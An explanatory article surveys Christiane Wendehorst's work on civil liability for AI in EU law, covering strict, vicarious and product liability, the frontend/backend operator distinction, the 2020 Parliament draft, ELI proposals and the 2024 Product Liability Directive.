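# Christiane Wendehorst on civil liability for AI and the EU AI Act

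## Who Christiane Wendehorst is, and the distinctions her work rests on

Christiane Wendehorst is Professor of Civil Law at the University of Vienna. Since 2018 she has taken part in the European debate on civil liability for artificial intelligence (AI), the question of who must compensate a person whom an AI system has harmed. Her views matter in that debate partly because she helped to write several of the documents behind the EU's proposals. In 2018 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, set up an Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, and Wendehorst co-wrote the report that the mainly academic half of the group submitted in 2019. Wendehorst (2022), in *AI liability in Europe*, describes that report as a basis for the EU's later work. The University of Vienna's *List of Publications* (2025) includes several more texts from the same process. Among them are a 2021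 study for the Commission on the safety and liability aspects of software, which she wrote with Yannic Duller, and a complete draft for a new product liability directive, which she and six colleagues published in 2022. (A directive is an EU law that each Member State must turn into national law.)

It was not obvious that the EU should legislate on AI liability. Apart from product liability and a few special areas, national law governs liability outside contract, and the Member States' rules are old, elaborate and different from one another. Wendehorst says this is why AI liability proved harder to regulate than other digital topics, and why the Commission took so long.

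She has held the Vienna chair since 2008, according to the University of Vienna's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024). She was a founding member of the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent non-profit organisation that drafts model rules and comments on EU legislation, and its President from 2017 to 2021. According to ELI's *Scientific Director* page, she still holds that post and was appointed in September 2021, although some of her biographical notes give 2022 as the start.

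In 2018 and 2019 she co-chaired the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that advised the German federal government on rules for data and algorithms. Its 240-page Opinion of 2019 overlaps with her own work at several points. For example, the Commission supported a rule under which a business would be liable for the mistakes of an AI system much as it is for those of an employee. Since 2025 she has also advised the American Law Institute (ALI), ELI's older counterpart in the United States, on a project called "Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence". The University of Vienna's *Christiane Wendehorst appointed as an advisor by the American Law Institute* (2025) says the project aims to give courts, regulators and technology companies clear guidelines on who should bear the damage that AI causes.

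### Connected devices and the data they produce

Before she turned to AI liability, Wendehorst worked on contracts for digital products. In 2015 the European Commission proposed two directives, one on digital content and services such as music streaming and one on the sale of goods, including smart watches, and Parliament and Council adopted both in May 2019 (European Commission, *Digital contracts for Europe*). In *From the Common European Sales Law (CESL) to the Digital Single Market* (2015), Wendehorst listed the issues then under consultation, which for digital products included the supplier's right to modify a contract and how a customer could end a long-term one. In 2016 she wrote a study for the European Parliament on whether goods and digital content are "two worlds apart", and another for a German consumer advisory council on possession and ownership in the Internet of Things, the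 network of everyday objects that collect and exchange data.

Her largest project in this field was the American Law Institute and European Law Institute's *ALI/ELI Principles for a Data Economy* (2023), a set of model rules for legislators, courts and contracting parties. She and Neil Cohen were its Reporters, meaning its principal drafters, and the members of both institutes approved the text in 2021. Its central concept is "co-generated data", meaning data that one party controls but somebody else helped to generate, for instance by owning or operating the device that recorded it. The Principles leave open whether a contributor's rights in such data amount to ownership, and concentrate on what the contributor can demand. The contributor may have a right to access the data, to have errors corrected or to make the controller stop using the data in a certain way. A right to a share of the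 profits arises only in exceptional cases. Whether any of these rights exists depends on the contributor's share in generating the data, the reasons for the request, the legitimate interests of the controller and third parties, the balance of bargaining power and the public interest.

Thomas, Wendehorst and colleagues (2021), in *Response of the European Law Institute*, applied these ideas to the Data Act, an EU law then in preparation. In one example, a farm buys a smart tractor, and the manufacturer feeds the soil data into a database for people who want to buy farmland. The farm could require the manufacturer to stop if this use was likely to cause the farm significant harm, and if the farm had supplied the data for a quite different purpose and could not reasonably have been expected to supply it had it foreseen the harm. For dealings between businesses, the response recommended a general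 unfairness test for terms and practices concerning co-generated data, with lists of practices that are always unfair or presumed unfair. The test had to cover practices as well as contract terms because the problem is often that the contract has no term on data access. The response also proposed that owners and long-term users of a connected device should be able to transfer all the data it generates, not just personal data, and that manufacturers should disclose what data their devices produce and how others can obtain it.

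All of this lies outside liability law, but it rests on the observation that a connected product keeps changing after its sale. Wendehorst carried that observation over into her work on liability, and in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter written mostly in spring 2021, she calls this property "openness". Updates, data feeds and cloud services can all alter how safe a product is. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive (PLD) of 1985, by contrast, liability depended on how safe the product was when the producer first put it into circulation. If a garden watering system was safe on that day and a later update makes it flood the neighbour's cellar, the neighbour may have no claim under the 1985 rules. Connected products also make the cause of damage harder to find. The fault may lie in the watering system, in a humidity sensor that the owner bought separately, or in another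 company's weather data.

### Types of liability

Shifting a loss from the person who suffered it to somebody else requires a justification, and Wendehorst classifies liability rules by the justification they rely on. The details vary between European countries, but she finds the same four groups across them.

Fault liability, which is justified by the defendant's intent or negligence, is the most important kind of liability in most countries. A gardener who carelessly drives a lawnmower over a child's foot is liable on this ground. Because a moment's negligence can cause an almost endless chain of losses, legal systems usually add a further condition, for example that the defendant broke a law or infringed a specially protected interest such as life, health or property.

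Non-compliance liability arises when someone breaks a specific rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred. If an online shop misuses a customer's personal data, for example, the customer can claim compensation under Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Wendehorst calls this liability "accessory" because it cannot exist without another law that sets out the duties. That law can also make a claim easier to prove. Under EU anti-discrimination law, a claimant need only establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then prove that there was none.

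Defect liability holds someone liable because a thing was unsafe. Product liability is the main example. Someone scalded because a new kettle left the factory with a loose handle can claim from the producer without proving that anyone was careless, but must still prove that the kettle was defective. Many countries let producers escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, and Wendehorst notes that this defence brings product liability close to fault liability. She also includes various national rules on dangerous objects and rules on badly performed services in this group, and acknowledges that "defect liability" is not an established technical term.

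Wendehorst thinks lawyers should use the term "strict liability" for liability that requires neither fault nor a defect. It depends more or less on causation alone, perhaps with a defence for events beyond anyone's control. For example, in the vast majority of EU countries, a car's owner must pay for any death, injury or property damage the car causes, however well the driver behaved, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. Legislators usually reserve strict liability for activities that cause serious or frequent harm even when nobody is at fault, or for cases where victims would find it too difficult to prove fault or a defect.

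Many lawyers use "strict liability" more loosely, for any liability without fault, and Wendehorst adopted a wider definition in her 2022 explainer. The definition matters because a politician who calls for strict liability for AI may mean that victims should have to prove a defect, or that they should have to prove nothing beyond causation, and the two rules would place very different burdens on industry.

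Vicarious liability, which is liability for the conduct of others, does not belong to a single category in this scheme. An employer may have to pay when a cleaner negligently knocks over a passer-by, even if the employer chose and supervised the cleaner with care. Some national versions, such as a provision of the Austrian Civil Code, depend on whether the helper was generally unfit for the job. Others depend on whether the helper fell below an objective standard of care. Wendehorst therefore regards certain forms of vicarious liability as closely related to defect liability, with a person in place of the faulty object. This parallel between helpers and machines is important to her later argument for extending vicarious liability to AI systems that do an employee's work.

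AI causes more difficulty for some of these categories than for others. Wendehorst uses "autonomy" to mean that nobody can fully predict how software, especially software built with machine learning, will react to new situations. She uses "opacity" to mean that the system's behaviour is hard to explain even afterwards. Together, these properties weaken fault liability, because it is difficult to trace harm back to a careless human, and product liability, because it is difficult to identify anything in the code that counts as a defect. Strict liability avoids both problems because the victim does not have to prove fault or a defect.

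### Safety risks and fundamental rights risks

Wendehorst also distinguishes two types of harm. The first, safety risks, traditionally covers death, personal injury and damage to property. She would add damage to data and to the functioning of other digital systems. She argues that if faulty software wipes a company's customer records from the cloud, the legal consequences should be the same as if it had destroyed a hard disk or a cabinet of paper files, because the records served the same function. Courts and scholars in several countries still disagree about this, and Wendehorst does not suggest that the law should treat all data exactly like physical property.

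Fundamental rights risks, which Wendehorst used to call "social" risks, include discrimination, manipulation, exploitation and humiliation. The harm is primarily non-economic and does not simply follow from a physical injury, but it can have economic effects. For example, a recruitment system that favours men discriminates against female applicants and also costs them income. Wendehorst also uses the term for harm to society as a whole, such as damage to democracy or the rule of law.

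She warns against overemphasizing the boundary and discusses three areas where it blurs. One is psychological harm. Depression that meets the World Health Organization's diagnostic criteria is an ordinary safety risk, whereas stress or anxiety without a diagnosis is a fundamental rights risk, and the two are not always easy to tell apart. Another is cybersecurity. A data leak or network failure is not itself a physical event, but she treats such risks as essentially safety risks because they usually lead to property damage, in her broad sense, and sometimes endanger lives.

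The remaining area is pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. An example is the money consumers lose when a company uses AI to manipulate them into buying overpriced goods. A hospital bill after medical AI causes an operation to fail is not a pure economic loss, because it follows from the injury. Outside contract, most legal systems compensate pure economic loss only if there is an additional element, such as fraud or other unlawful behaviour, so Wendehorst places it nearer to fundamental rights risks. The classification matters because many of the losses people suffer from automated decisions about credit, insurance or employment are purely financial.

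Wendehorst considers fundamental rights risks "much more specific to the nature of AI systems" than the risk of physical accidents, and she finds that liability law largely fails to cover them.

The first claim is open to question, because people discriminated against and manipulated one another long before AI, and Wendehorst herself writes that opacity and unpredictability pose similar challenges wherever AI is used, whether in a vehicle or a bank. The comparison still has some merit. A robotic lawnmower injures a foot in much the same way as an ordinary one, and courts have long experience with such accidents. But when a system that assesses job applicants replaces a person's judgement, a court no longer has that person's conduct to examine.

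Her claim about the gap in the law is stronger, and her classification of liability shows why. Those who deploy a harmful system are often not at fault, and a victim has little chance of proving that the producer was. Product liability, at least under the 1985 directive, covers injury and property damage, and strict liability is also almost entirely limited to physical risks. Vicarious liability could help if courts applied it to machines, but only where a human in the machine's place would have been liable. That leaves non-compliance liability, for which some of the necessary duties already exist. A woman rejected by a biased recruitment system can rely on anti-discrimination law, and other victims can use the GDPR or the rules on unfair commercial practices. But someone rejected arbitrarily, for reasons unrelated to sex or ethnicity, may well have no claim under any of these laws. Wendehorst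 thought new legislation on AI safety might supply the missing duties, which is one reason she examined the EU's AI Act so closely.

The Commission's 2021 consultation on AI liability nonetheless concentrated on accidents. Wendehorst thought the most plausible explanation was that a general rule on fundamental rights risks would have affected consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data protection law, and so involved too many separate areas of responsibility within the EU institutions.

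### Timeline

- **16 February 2017:** The European Parliament adopts a resolution on robotics that includes a much-criticised suggestion of "electronic personhood" for the most advanced robots.
- **2018:** The Commission establishes the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies.
- **November 2019:** The Commission publishes the report that Wendehorst co-wrote as a member of the group.
- **20 October 2020:** Parliament adopts a resolution with a full draft regulation on liability for AI systems.
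- **21 April 2021:** The Commission proposes the AI Act.
- **28 September 2022:** The Commission proposes a new PLD and a separate AI Liability Directive (AILD).
- **2024:** The EU adopts the AI Act, as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and the new PLD, as Directive (EU) 2024/2853.
- **October 2025:** The Commission withdraws its proposal for the AILD.

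## When the business using the AI should pay

A gardener who carelessly drives a mower over a child's foot is liable, and the gardener's employer may be too. The claim is much harder if an autonomous mower does the same thing, as Wendehorst sets out in her 2022 explainer. The child cannot sue the mower, and in most European countries the owner is liable only for breaching a duty of care, for example by using the mower for a task it was not designed for, leaving it unmonitored or neglecting its updates. If the owner was careful and the child cannot prove a defect for which the manufacturer is liable, the child receives nothing.

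Wendehorst would make operators strictly liable for devices that pose a high physical risk. A business would also be vicariously liable when it uses an AI system for work that an employee would otherwise do. Ordinary fault liability would continue alongside both. For instance, a retailer that keeps flying delivery drones in a storm that was forecast would be liable for its carelessness, whether or not it was also strictly liable for the drones.

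### Which devices justify strict liability

Wendehorst's position builds on a report she co-wrote for the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019). The experts recommended strict liability for technologies that operate in non-private environments and may typically cause significant harm, and they judged significance by how frequent and severe the harm is likely to be. They did not think a technology's novelty was a sufficient reason to impose it. Most countries already impose strict liability for comparable dangers such as cars, and the experts thought the law should treat victims of similar dangers alike.

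In practice, this suggests strict liability for objects above a certain weight and speed that move where they may hit outsiders. In one of the report's examples, a factory robot carrying heavy parts leaves its path because its sensors malfunction, exits the building and runs into a passer-by. The passer-by should be able to claim from the factory without proving fault. The experts would generally exclude smart home appliances. They also doubted that strict liability was appropriate for stationary surgical and industrial robots, which endanger few people. Those people usually have other protection, patients through a contract with the hospital and factory staff through workers' compensation.

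Wendehorst likewise would consider strict liability for large cleaning machines, lawnmowers and delivery vehicles in public spaces, but not for a small robot vacuum cleaner. She gives the example of a vacuum cleaner that injures somebody in a retirement home. The home might have been careless, running it unsupervised when elderly residents might stumble over it, or the machine might have broken loose from a locked area because it was defective. Wendehorst would not mind making the home strictly liable in such a case, but she worries that the same rule would force millions of businesses that clean their offices with these machines at night to buy insurance, which would "benefit no one but the insurance industry".

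She would apply the same rule to machines that humans drive. For someone run over by a heavy sweeping machine, it makes little difference whether software or a person was steering. If the machine's weight, speed and surroundings justify strict liability, they normally do so in either case. A law limited to AI would therefore create a new inconsistency by giving two people with the same injury different claims.

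Even for the devices it covers, Wendehorst thinks strict liability should extend only to safety risks in her broad sense, and only to those characteristic of the device. If legislators made the operators of smart watering systems strictly liable, the rule should cover a flood but not a finger cut on a sharp handle. She would include harm caused by someone hacking the device, since the victim will often be unable to identify the hacker. She wants to keep the regime narrow because strict liability can fall on someone who took every possible precaution, so the danger has to be serious enough to justify that.

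In *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the Italian private lawyers Bertolini and Episcopo (2021) consider the experts' risk test circular, because the report does not specify how severe or frequent harm must be for strict liability to apply. They argue that a doctor using diagnostic software might not learn which standard of liability applied until a patient had been harmed and a judge had ruled. There is often little data on how dangerous a new technology is. They also see no reason to deny strict liability to people with small claims, who are the least likely to sue if proof is expensive. Finally, they question the emphasis on public spaces and movement, since a smart home application could set a house on fire and kill the guests, and trading software can cause severe losses without moving.

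The charge of vagueness is persuasive if courts have to apply the test case by case, but weaker if the law lists the devices, which is the method Wendehorst discusses. Bertolini and Episcopo reply that a list would make the general definition superfluous, but legislators would still need criteria for compiling it. The house fire is a better objection, because the guests are in as much danger as a pedestrian but would have to rely on fault or product liability. Wendehorst deliberately leaves out trading losses because she thinks strict liability is the wrong rule for purely financial harm.

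### Frontend and backend operators

Traditional strict liability falls on the owner or keeper of a thing. The experts found these concepts unhelpful for products that depend on continuous updates and services, and preferred "operator", meaning the person who controls the risk of using a technology and benefits from its use. They also adopted a distinction Wendehorst had developed between two kinds of operator. The frontend operator primarily decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it. The backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential support.

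The private owner of a self-driving car is its frontend operator, because the owner decides whether to take it shopping or on a business trip. The manufacturer or another company is the backend operator if it supplies navigation, maps and software updates and decides when the car needs maintenance. That company may also benefit from every journey, for instance through the data the car generates. A company that runs a fleet of such cars as a transport service can be both the frontend and the backend operator.

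Where the frontend and backend operators are different, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies would impose strict liability on whichever has more control over the risks of the operation. The group chose control over benefit as the test because benefit is often very difficult to quantify. The frontend operator will often have more control, but control shifts towards the backend operator as systems become more autonomous. Since a victim could hardly be expected to work out who had more control after an accident, the group wanted legislators to decide in advance which operator is liable. For highly automated cars, for example, the law could designate the provider that runs the system and enters the car in the national register. That provider would buy the insurance and recover the premiums through its fees.

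In 2020 Wendehorst developed this into a distinction between old and new types of device. For cars and larger drones, most national laws already make the owner or long-term user strictly liable. She would keep those rules the same with or without AI, although legislators might shift the burden to the backend operator above a certain level of automation. For devices that were never dangerous enough to attract strict liability before AI, she would place strict liability on the backend operator or producer, who has most control over the AI-specific risks, or at most on a business that uses the device. She also thought ordinary users could not be expected to follow the list of high-risk systems then being proposed, which might change every six months, and adjust their insurance to it. She did not want consumers to face this liability under any circumstances.

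Gerhard Wagner, a German law professor who examined the European Parliament's proposal in 2021, argued for placing liability on manufacturers instead of operators. The argument is that users have less and less influence over how autonomous systems behave, while the manufacturer can change the design. The expert group had discussed the same argument for self-driving cars. Human error used to cause most road accidents, but malfunctioning technology may cause most future ones. The producer would then be the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. But the owner still decides when and where to use the car. Wendehorst points out that somebody who commutes in an autonomous car every day exposes others to far more risk than somebody who uses the same model for a weekly shopping trip. The experts added that manufacturers would pass their insurance costs on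 to owners through the price anyway.

That last point is a weak objection to Wagner. If owners end up paying in either case, liability should depend on who can better prevent accidents, and with a fully self-driving car that is probably the manufacturer. The answer may be different for a cleaning robot, because a business that runs one in a crowded corridor creates much of the danger itself. Wendehorst is also closer to Wagner than the phrase "operator liability" suggests, because she prefers to hold backend operators and producers liable when a device is new.

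Bertolini and Episcopo raise a different objection, that operator liability adds defendants without removing any. After a crash involving a self-driving car, the victim might have claims against the producer, a backend operator, the owner and the driver. Working out their shares is expensive, and some victims may give up or sue the weakest party, such as the owner, who may lack the money to pursue the producer afterwards. Bertolini and Episcopo would prefer a "single entry point", meaning one party whom the victim can always sue first and who can insure against the claims. The expert group's suggestion that legislators designate the responsible operator would partly achieve this, but the producer would still be separately liable.

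### Legal personhood for AI

The European Parliament's 2017 idea of "electronic personhood" would in theory have provided a single defendant, the robot itself. Much of the opposition was ethical, because critics feared that it would blur the difference between people and things. Wendehorst objects mainly on practical grounds, since a robot can pay compensation only if somebody gives it money or insurance. It is simpler to make the producer or operator liable and let them buy the insurance. Personhood might also help the people responsible for the robot avoid liability.

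The expert group illustrated this with a car that is liable for its own accidents. If the car's assets are too small, victims will try to claim from whoever benefits from the car. If the assets are large enough to match existing compensation, personhood is a formality. The experts limited their conclusion to liability and took no position on questions of company law, such as whether an AI system could sit on a board.

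Bertolini and Episcopo agree that advanced machines are objects, but they would not rule out legal personhood for specific technologies. Companies are legal persons, and nobody thinks they are human. The law could require a system to be registered, with minimum capital and perhaps insurance, and those who built and operated it could hold shares, receive its earnings and bear its losses in proportion. Victims would know whom to sue. This is a reasonable answer to the ethical objection, but it does not show that the robot has to be the defendant. Legislators could make it just as clear whom to sue by naming one operator and requiring insurance.

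Another radical proposal was to replace liability with compensation funds that producers, and perhaps professional users, would pay for. Wendehorst considers this realistic only for particular fields, such as connected driving. Bertolini and Episcopo are more favourable to such funds, especially where a technology is too new or has too few users to support a working insurance market.

### Parliament's 2020 proposal

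The European Parliament cannot formally propose EU laws, but in October 2020 it sent the Commission a complete draft regulation on AI liability. The draft would have covered operators of every type of AI system, according to the Parliament's summary. Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable, with compulsory insurance and no defence except *force majeure*, an event beyond anyone's control. Operators of other systems would have been liable for fault, and courts would have presumed fault unless the operator proved otherwise.

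The draft adopted Wendehorst's division between frontend and backend operators. Either could be strictly liable, whereas the expert group would have held liable whichever had more control. The backend operator's liability applied only where the Product Liability Directive did not already cover it.

Wendehorst considered the proposal much more mature than the 2017 resolution, but she found serious faults in it. The annex meant to list the high-risk systems was blank. A version from April 2020 had included a list, which met strong resistance because of its inconsistencies, and she suspected that agreeing on a better one had proved too difficult. It also made sense to wait for the AI Act's high-risk list. But without a list, nobody could answer the proposal's central question of who would be strictly liable.

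She also objected to its effect on consumers. Because the presumption of fault was not limited to businesses, it would have applied to anyone with a smart lawnmower or kitchen stove. To escape liability, owners would apparently have had to prove that they had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed every available update. On one reading, they would have been liable if they had missed an update, even if missing it could not have caused the accident. Few national laws had ever placed such a burden on consumers, and the draft took no account of their digital skills.

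Her strongest criticism concerned the types of harm the draft covered. Besides injury and property damage, it included "significant immaterial harm resulting in a verifiable economic loss". Wendehorst gives the example of recruitment software that advises an employer not to hire a candidate, who then loses the income from the job. Even if the advice was well founded and free of discrimination, the candidate would be entitled to full compensation, because strict liability requires only that the system caused the loss. This would happen only if the annex classified recruitment software as high-risk, but the annex was blank, so that remained possible.

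The example shows why causation is a poor basis for liability outside physical accidents. People have a general right not to be run over, but no general right to a job or a loan. Almost every selection disappoints somebody, and insurers could hardly calculate the cost of compensating everyone who is disappointed.

### Whether a new strict liability regime is worth having

Calls for strict liability continued after the Commission chose a different approach. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs, Bertolini (2025) recommended a strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems, with a single responsible operator, to prevent Member States from developing conflicting rules. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary, he concluded that neither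 the new Product Liability Directive nor the proposed AI Liability Directive dealt adequately with the risks of systems the AI Act classifies as high-risk.

Having a single operator would address the complaint that he and Episcopo had made about the 2019 report. But Wendehorst's earlier work gives a reason to object to the other half of the proposal. She had argued that liability law should not simply borrow the AI Act's high-risk category, because a good reason for checking a product before sale is not necessarily a good reason for strict liability. Some high-risk products are normally safe unless clearly defective, and for those, product liability may be enough.

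She has also doubted whether Europe needs a new strict liability regime. In 2020 she suggested that a small change to product liability law might achieve the same result with less disruption, and that the main benefit of a separate regime would be symbolic. It might increase public trust and end diverging national debates. In 2022 she noted that most AI systems likely to injure people, such as autonomous cars, aircraft and trains, already fall under strict liability in the vast majority of EU countries. The United Kingdom still relies on fault for road accidents, but a 2018 law makes insurers cover harm caused by self-driving vehicles. The debate about self-driving cars is therefore mostly about whether owners or manufacturers should pay for the insurance. The few exceptions to strict liability include lawnmowers, cleaning robots and very small drones, and she asked whether extending the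 existing vehicle and aircraft laws to them would be simpler.

For accidents, this is a good argument, and it weakens her own case for strict operator liability. It does not help people who suffer financial loss or discrimination because of an automated decision.

### Vicarious liability and the accountability gap

For those people Wendehorst relies on vicarious liability, and her main example is a bank. A customer with a temporary cash shortage applies for credit. The bank refuses because of a mistaken credit score, and the customer has to sell a business below its market price. The bank would normally be liable if a clerk had negligently miscalculated the score, but it may escape liability if software produced the same score. Many courts refuse to apply the rules on employees to machines, so the customer has to show that the bank itself was at fault. The bank can reply that it bought the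 system from a recognised company and met all its obligations in using it. Product liability does not help the customer either, because it excludes purely financial loss.

Wendehorst calls this an "accountability gap", because nobody is liable for the software's mistake, though somebody would have been liable if a human had made it. The gap rewards businesses for replacing staff with software, even if the software is no better. Reversing the burden of proof would not close the gap, because a bank that had been careful could still prove it.

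She proposes treating an AI system's malfunction like an employee's poor performance. The bank would be liable for its credit-scoring software to the same extent as for a clerk's negligence. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended this principle in 2019, with a hospital as its example. If a surgical robot injures a patient through an unforeseeable malfunction, the hospital should be liable as it would be for a surgeon's comparable misconduct, even if the hospital itself met every duty of care.

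Unlike Parliament's draft, the rule makes the business liable only if it owed the victim a duty, under a statute or a contract, that a human could have breached in the same way. If a bank would not be liable for a clerk's decision, it is not liable when software makes the same decision. A job applicant whom an employer rightly rejected would therefore receive no compensation, but one rejected because of unlawful discrimination could claim it.

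Under the more modest of the two versions Wendehorst describes, EU law would require each country to apply its existing rules on liability for employees to AI systems. This would be easier to fit into national law, but it would preserve the large differences between countries. Under the more ambitious version, a uniform European rule would make businesses and public authorities liable whenever an employee or AI system acting for them fell below the standard that could reasonably be expected, for whatever reason. Wendehorst acknowledges that this comes close to strict liability, because the victim would not have to prove fault or a defect. But the victim would still have to show that the performance was inadequate.

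That requires a benchmark, because software cannot be negligent in the way a clerk can. The expert group reached no final conclusion, but found it most convincing to start with the standard for humans. If a surgical robot makes a cut twice as long as a human surgeon would have made, its performance was clearly inadequate. Once machines are better than humans at preventing harm, they should be compared with other technology on the market. If the robot's cut was shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would have made, courts would decide whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, just as they decide whether a hospital should have bought a better X-ray machine.

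Wendehorst uses the same comparison where no human could have done the task, for example because it requires too much computing power. She then measures the AI against comparable technology that the business could be expected to use. A business therefore cannot avoid liability merely because its software has no human equivalent, but not every business has to buy the best system available.

The benchmark would be harder to apply to credit scores than to surgery, because a score is a prediction and even a careful assessment can turn out to be wrong. Wendehorst would ask whether the bank assessed the customer properly under the criteria that the law prescribes or the bank itself has stated. This test works if the software used the wrong income figure, but it is less helpful if the software weighed hundreds of factors in a way that nobody can explain, since the customer may then struggle to prove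 that anything went wrong. Vicarious liability removes the need to prove the bank's fault, but the system is still opaque.

The Commission left this solution out of its 2021 consultation. Wendehorst found that regrettable and thought that it had little chance of adoption.

Courts can sometimes attribute an AI system's output to a business without new legislation. In May 2026 a German court in Hamm held a business responsible for its chatbot's false statements and ordered it to stop them. The ruling supports Wendehorst's view that using AI should not relieve a business of responsibility, but the court awarded no damages. German law generally allows an order to stop without proof of fault, whereas compensation usually requires fault or a special rule. A court could therefore follow the Hamm ruling and still leave the bank's customer without compensation.

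## When the producer should pay, and what the victim must prove

If a cleaning robot knocks somebody over and the business running it was careful, the victim's most promising claim is usually against the producer. The victim must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Wendehorst wanted the EU to make both easier to prove and to extend product liability to all software. The EU has since done much of this for physical accidents.

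### Why the 1985 directive fitted software badly

The EU wrote the 1985 PLD for physical goods. Lawyers generally agreed that it covered software installed on a device before sale, because the software was then part of the device. They disagreed about software sold on its own. *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation*, which Wendehorst co-wrote with Koch, Borghetti and others, discusses a smart watch that works only with another company's app. The response would let a wearer injured by a fault in the app claim from the watch's manufacturer, who could then recover the money from the app's developer. Under the 1985 rules it was uncertain whether a fault in the app made the watch defective.

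Under the directive, only defects present when a product entered circulation counted, so a producer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen later. That defence is reasonable for a kettle that its owner damaged, but it makes little sense if the producer caused the defect with an update. Another rule provided that a product did not become defective merely because a better one came out later. Koch and colleagues doubt that this rule still works for software, which needs regular updates to fix errors and security problems.

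Wendehorst and her Vienna colleague Yannic Duller proposed remedies in their study for the Commission, *Safety and liability related aspects of software* (2021), which sets out 20 guiding principles for legislators and courts. The basic one is that standalone software should count as a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. They would also make the producer of a device responsible for any software the producer describes as suitable for it, even if someone else supplies the software. A company whose add-on software changes how a device works would become responsible for the safety of the combination, as far as the changed function is concerned.

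The study also covers accidents that any of several connected products might have caused. Suppose the makers of a garden watering system and a humidity sensor recommend using them together, and one of the two must have caused a flood. If it is unduly difficult for the victim to prove which, both makers should be liable for the whole loss. Wendehorst and Duller wanted exceptions to their proposals where necessary, for example for open software development, so that liability would not disproportionately hinder writing and distributing software.

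Wendehorst's texts differ on data. The 2021 study defines software broadly enough to include an electronic map, because instructions and data are increasingly interchangeable. A year later, she and her six co-authors recommended leaving regularly supplied map data out of product liability, partly because those who receive it usually have a contract with the supplier. But a pedestrian hit because a car's map was wrong would usually have no such contract.

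### What the victim of a cleaning robot has to show

In its 2021 consultation on AI liability, the Commission worried that AI systems were too opaque and autonomous for victims to prove a defect. Wendehorst was not fully convinced. In her 2022 explainer, she doubted that a judge would expect somebody injured by a cleaning robot to analyse its code. Courts in many countries accept *prima facie* evidence, meaning they infer a fact from a typical course of events unless the other side gives them reason to doubt it. A robot that suddenly knocks a person over probably has a defect, so the victim might only have to show that the robot moved towards them and that they did not stumble over it. Wendehorst asked whether this was really so different from a traditional accident.

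She still saw a use for an explicit rule because some countries set a high standard of proof. If an AI product clearly malfunctioned, courts could infer that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The law could also require the producer to disclose technical specifications and system data. If the producer refused, the court could assume that the missing information would have hurt the producer's case.

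This approach works for the cleaning robot because everybody knows it should not drive into people. It is less useful when nobody can say in advance what the software should have done. Koch and colleagues similarly contrast a lawnmower, which obviously should not cut off parts of its user's body, with an AI algorithm, whose proper result may be far from obvious. A diagnostic program that misses one tumour may still be as accurate as anyone could reasonably expect, so a single mistake does not show it is defective.

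### The European Law Institute's proposals

Between 2021 and 2022 the ELI published three texts on how to reform the PLD. In the earliest, *Guiding Principles for Updating the Product Liability Directive for the Digital Age* (2021), Christian Twigg-Flesner, a law professor at the University of Warwick, set out the main changes needed for digital products. According to Koch and colleagues, the paper argued that victims should not have to rule out faulty data from outside sources as the cause of an accident. The producer would have to prove that such data caused the accident, and that nobody could reasonably have expected the product to filter it out.

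The response to the Commission's consultation followed in January 2022. Bernhard Koch of the University of Innsbruck led its seven authors, who included Twigg-Flesner and Wendehorst. They supported most of the earlier paper but warned against simply reversing the burden of proof. If the cause of an accident is very hard for the victim to prove, it may be just as hard for the producer to disprove, in which case the reversal decides who wins. They preferred starting with milder measures, such as making the producer hand over log files. They also wanted legislators to justify any rule that gave the victim of a self-driving car an easier claim than the victim of an ordinary one.

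While the group was working on its response, Wendehorst wrote a complete draft directive. The others had no time to discuss it before the deadline, so they met again that spring, with Wendehorst as chair and Koch and Jean-Sébastien Borghetti leading the drafting. The resulting *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2022), from the European Law Institute, let each country decide how to ease the victim's burden of proof, but required a full reversal of that burden in two situations. The first was when the producer had not equipped the product with a legally required recording function, or when whoever controlled the records would not give the victim reasonable access to them. The second was when the product broke a safety rule relating to the risk that had apparently materialised.

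The draft's most original part was Chapter III, which would have made companies liable for breaking their duties under product safety law. These duties continue after a sale and apply to other companies as well as producers. In one of the draft's examples, a producer recalls an electric scooter because of a fault in its speed control, but a shop keeps selling it. A customer who buys one after the recall and crashes because of the fault could sue the shop. If the battery caught fire instead, the shop would not be liable under this chapter, because ignoring the recall had not specifically increased the risk of fire.

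The victim would have to prove that the product was defective, that the duty was meant to prevent this type of harm and that the breach had increased the risk. The company would have to prove that it had complied with the duty, since it has the relevant records. Chapter III also covered pure economic loss, such as when criminals exploited a security gap in software to steal digital currency.

Chapter III was to apply to a list of safety laws that included the AI Act. The Commission's proposal for that Act gave victims no right to damages, and the ELI draft describes Chapter III as the "missing link". The chapter would have considerably improved the position of somebody injured by a high-risk AI system. It would have helped the bank customer with the mistaken credit score less, because it required a defective product and the draft defined a defect as a lack of safety.

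### The 2024 directive

The Commission proposed its own revision of the PLD in September 2022. In *ELI Feedback on the EC Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2023), a European Law Institute team, again chaired by Wendehorst, welcomed the proposal as largely balanced but asked for several changes. The EU adopted the final text in October 2024 as Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and Member States have until that date to turn it into national law. The 1985 rules continue to apply to older products, so somebody injured in 2028 by a robot sold in November 2026 will generally have to rely on them.

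| Issue | ELI draft (2022) | Directive (EU) 2024/2853 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Covers digital content and digital services | Covers software, including AI and cloud software, but not mere information |
| Updates | Producer liable for defects from authorised updates, and for missing updates that safety law requires | Producer liable for defects from updates under its control, and for missing updates needed for safety |
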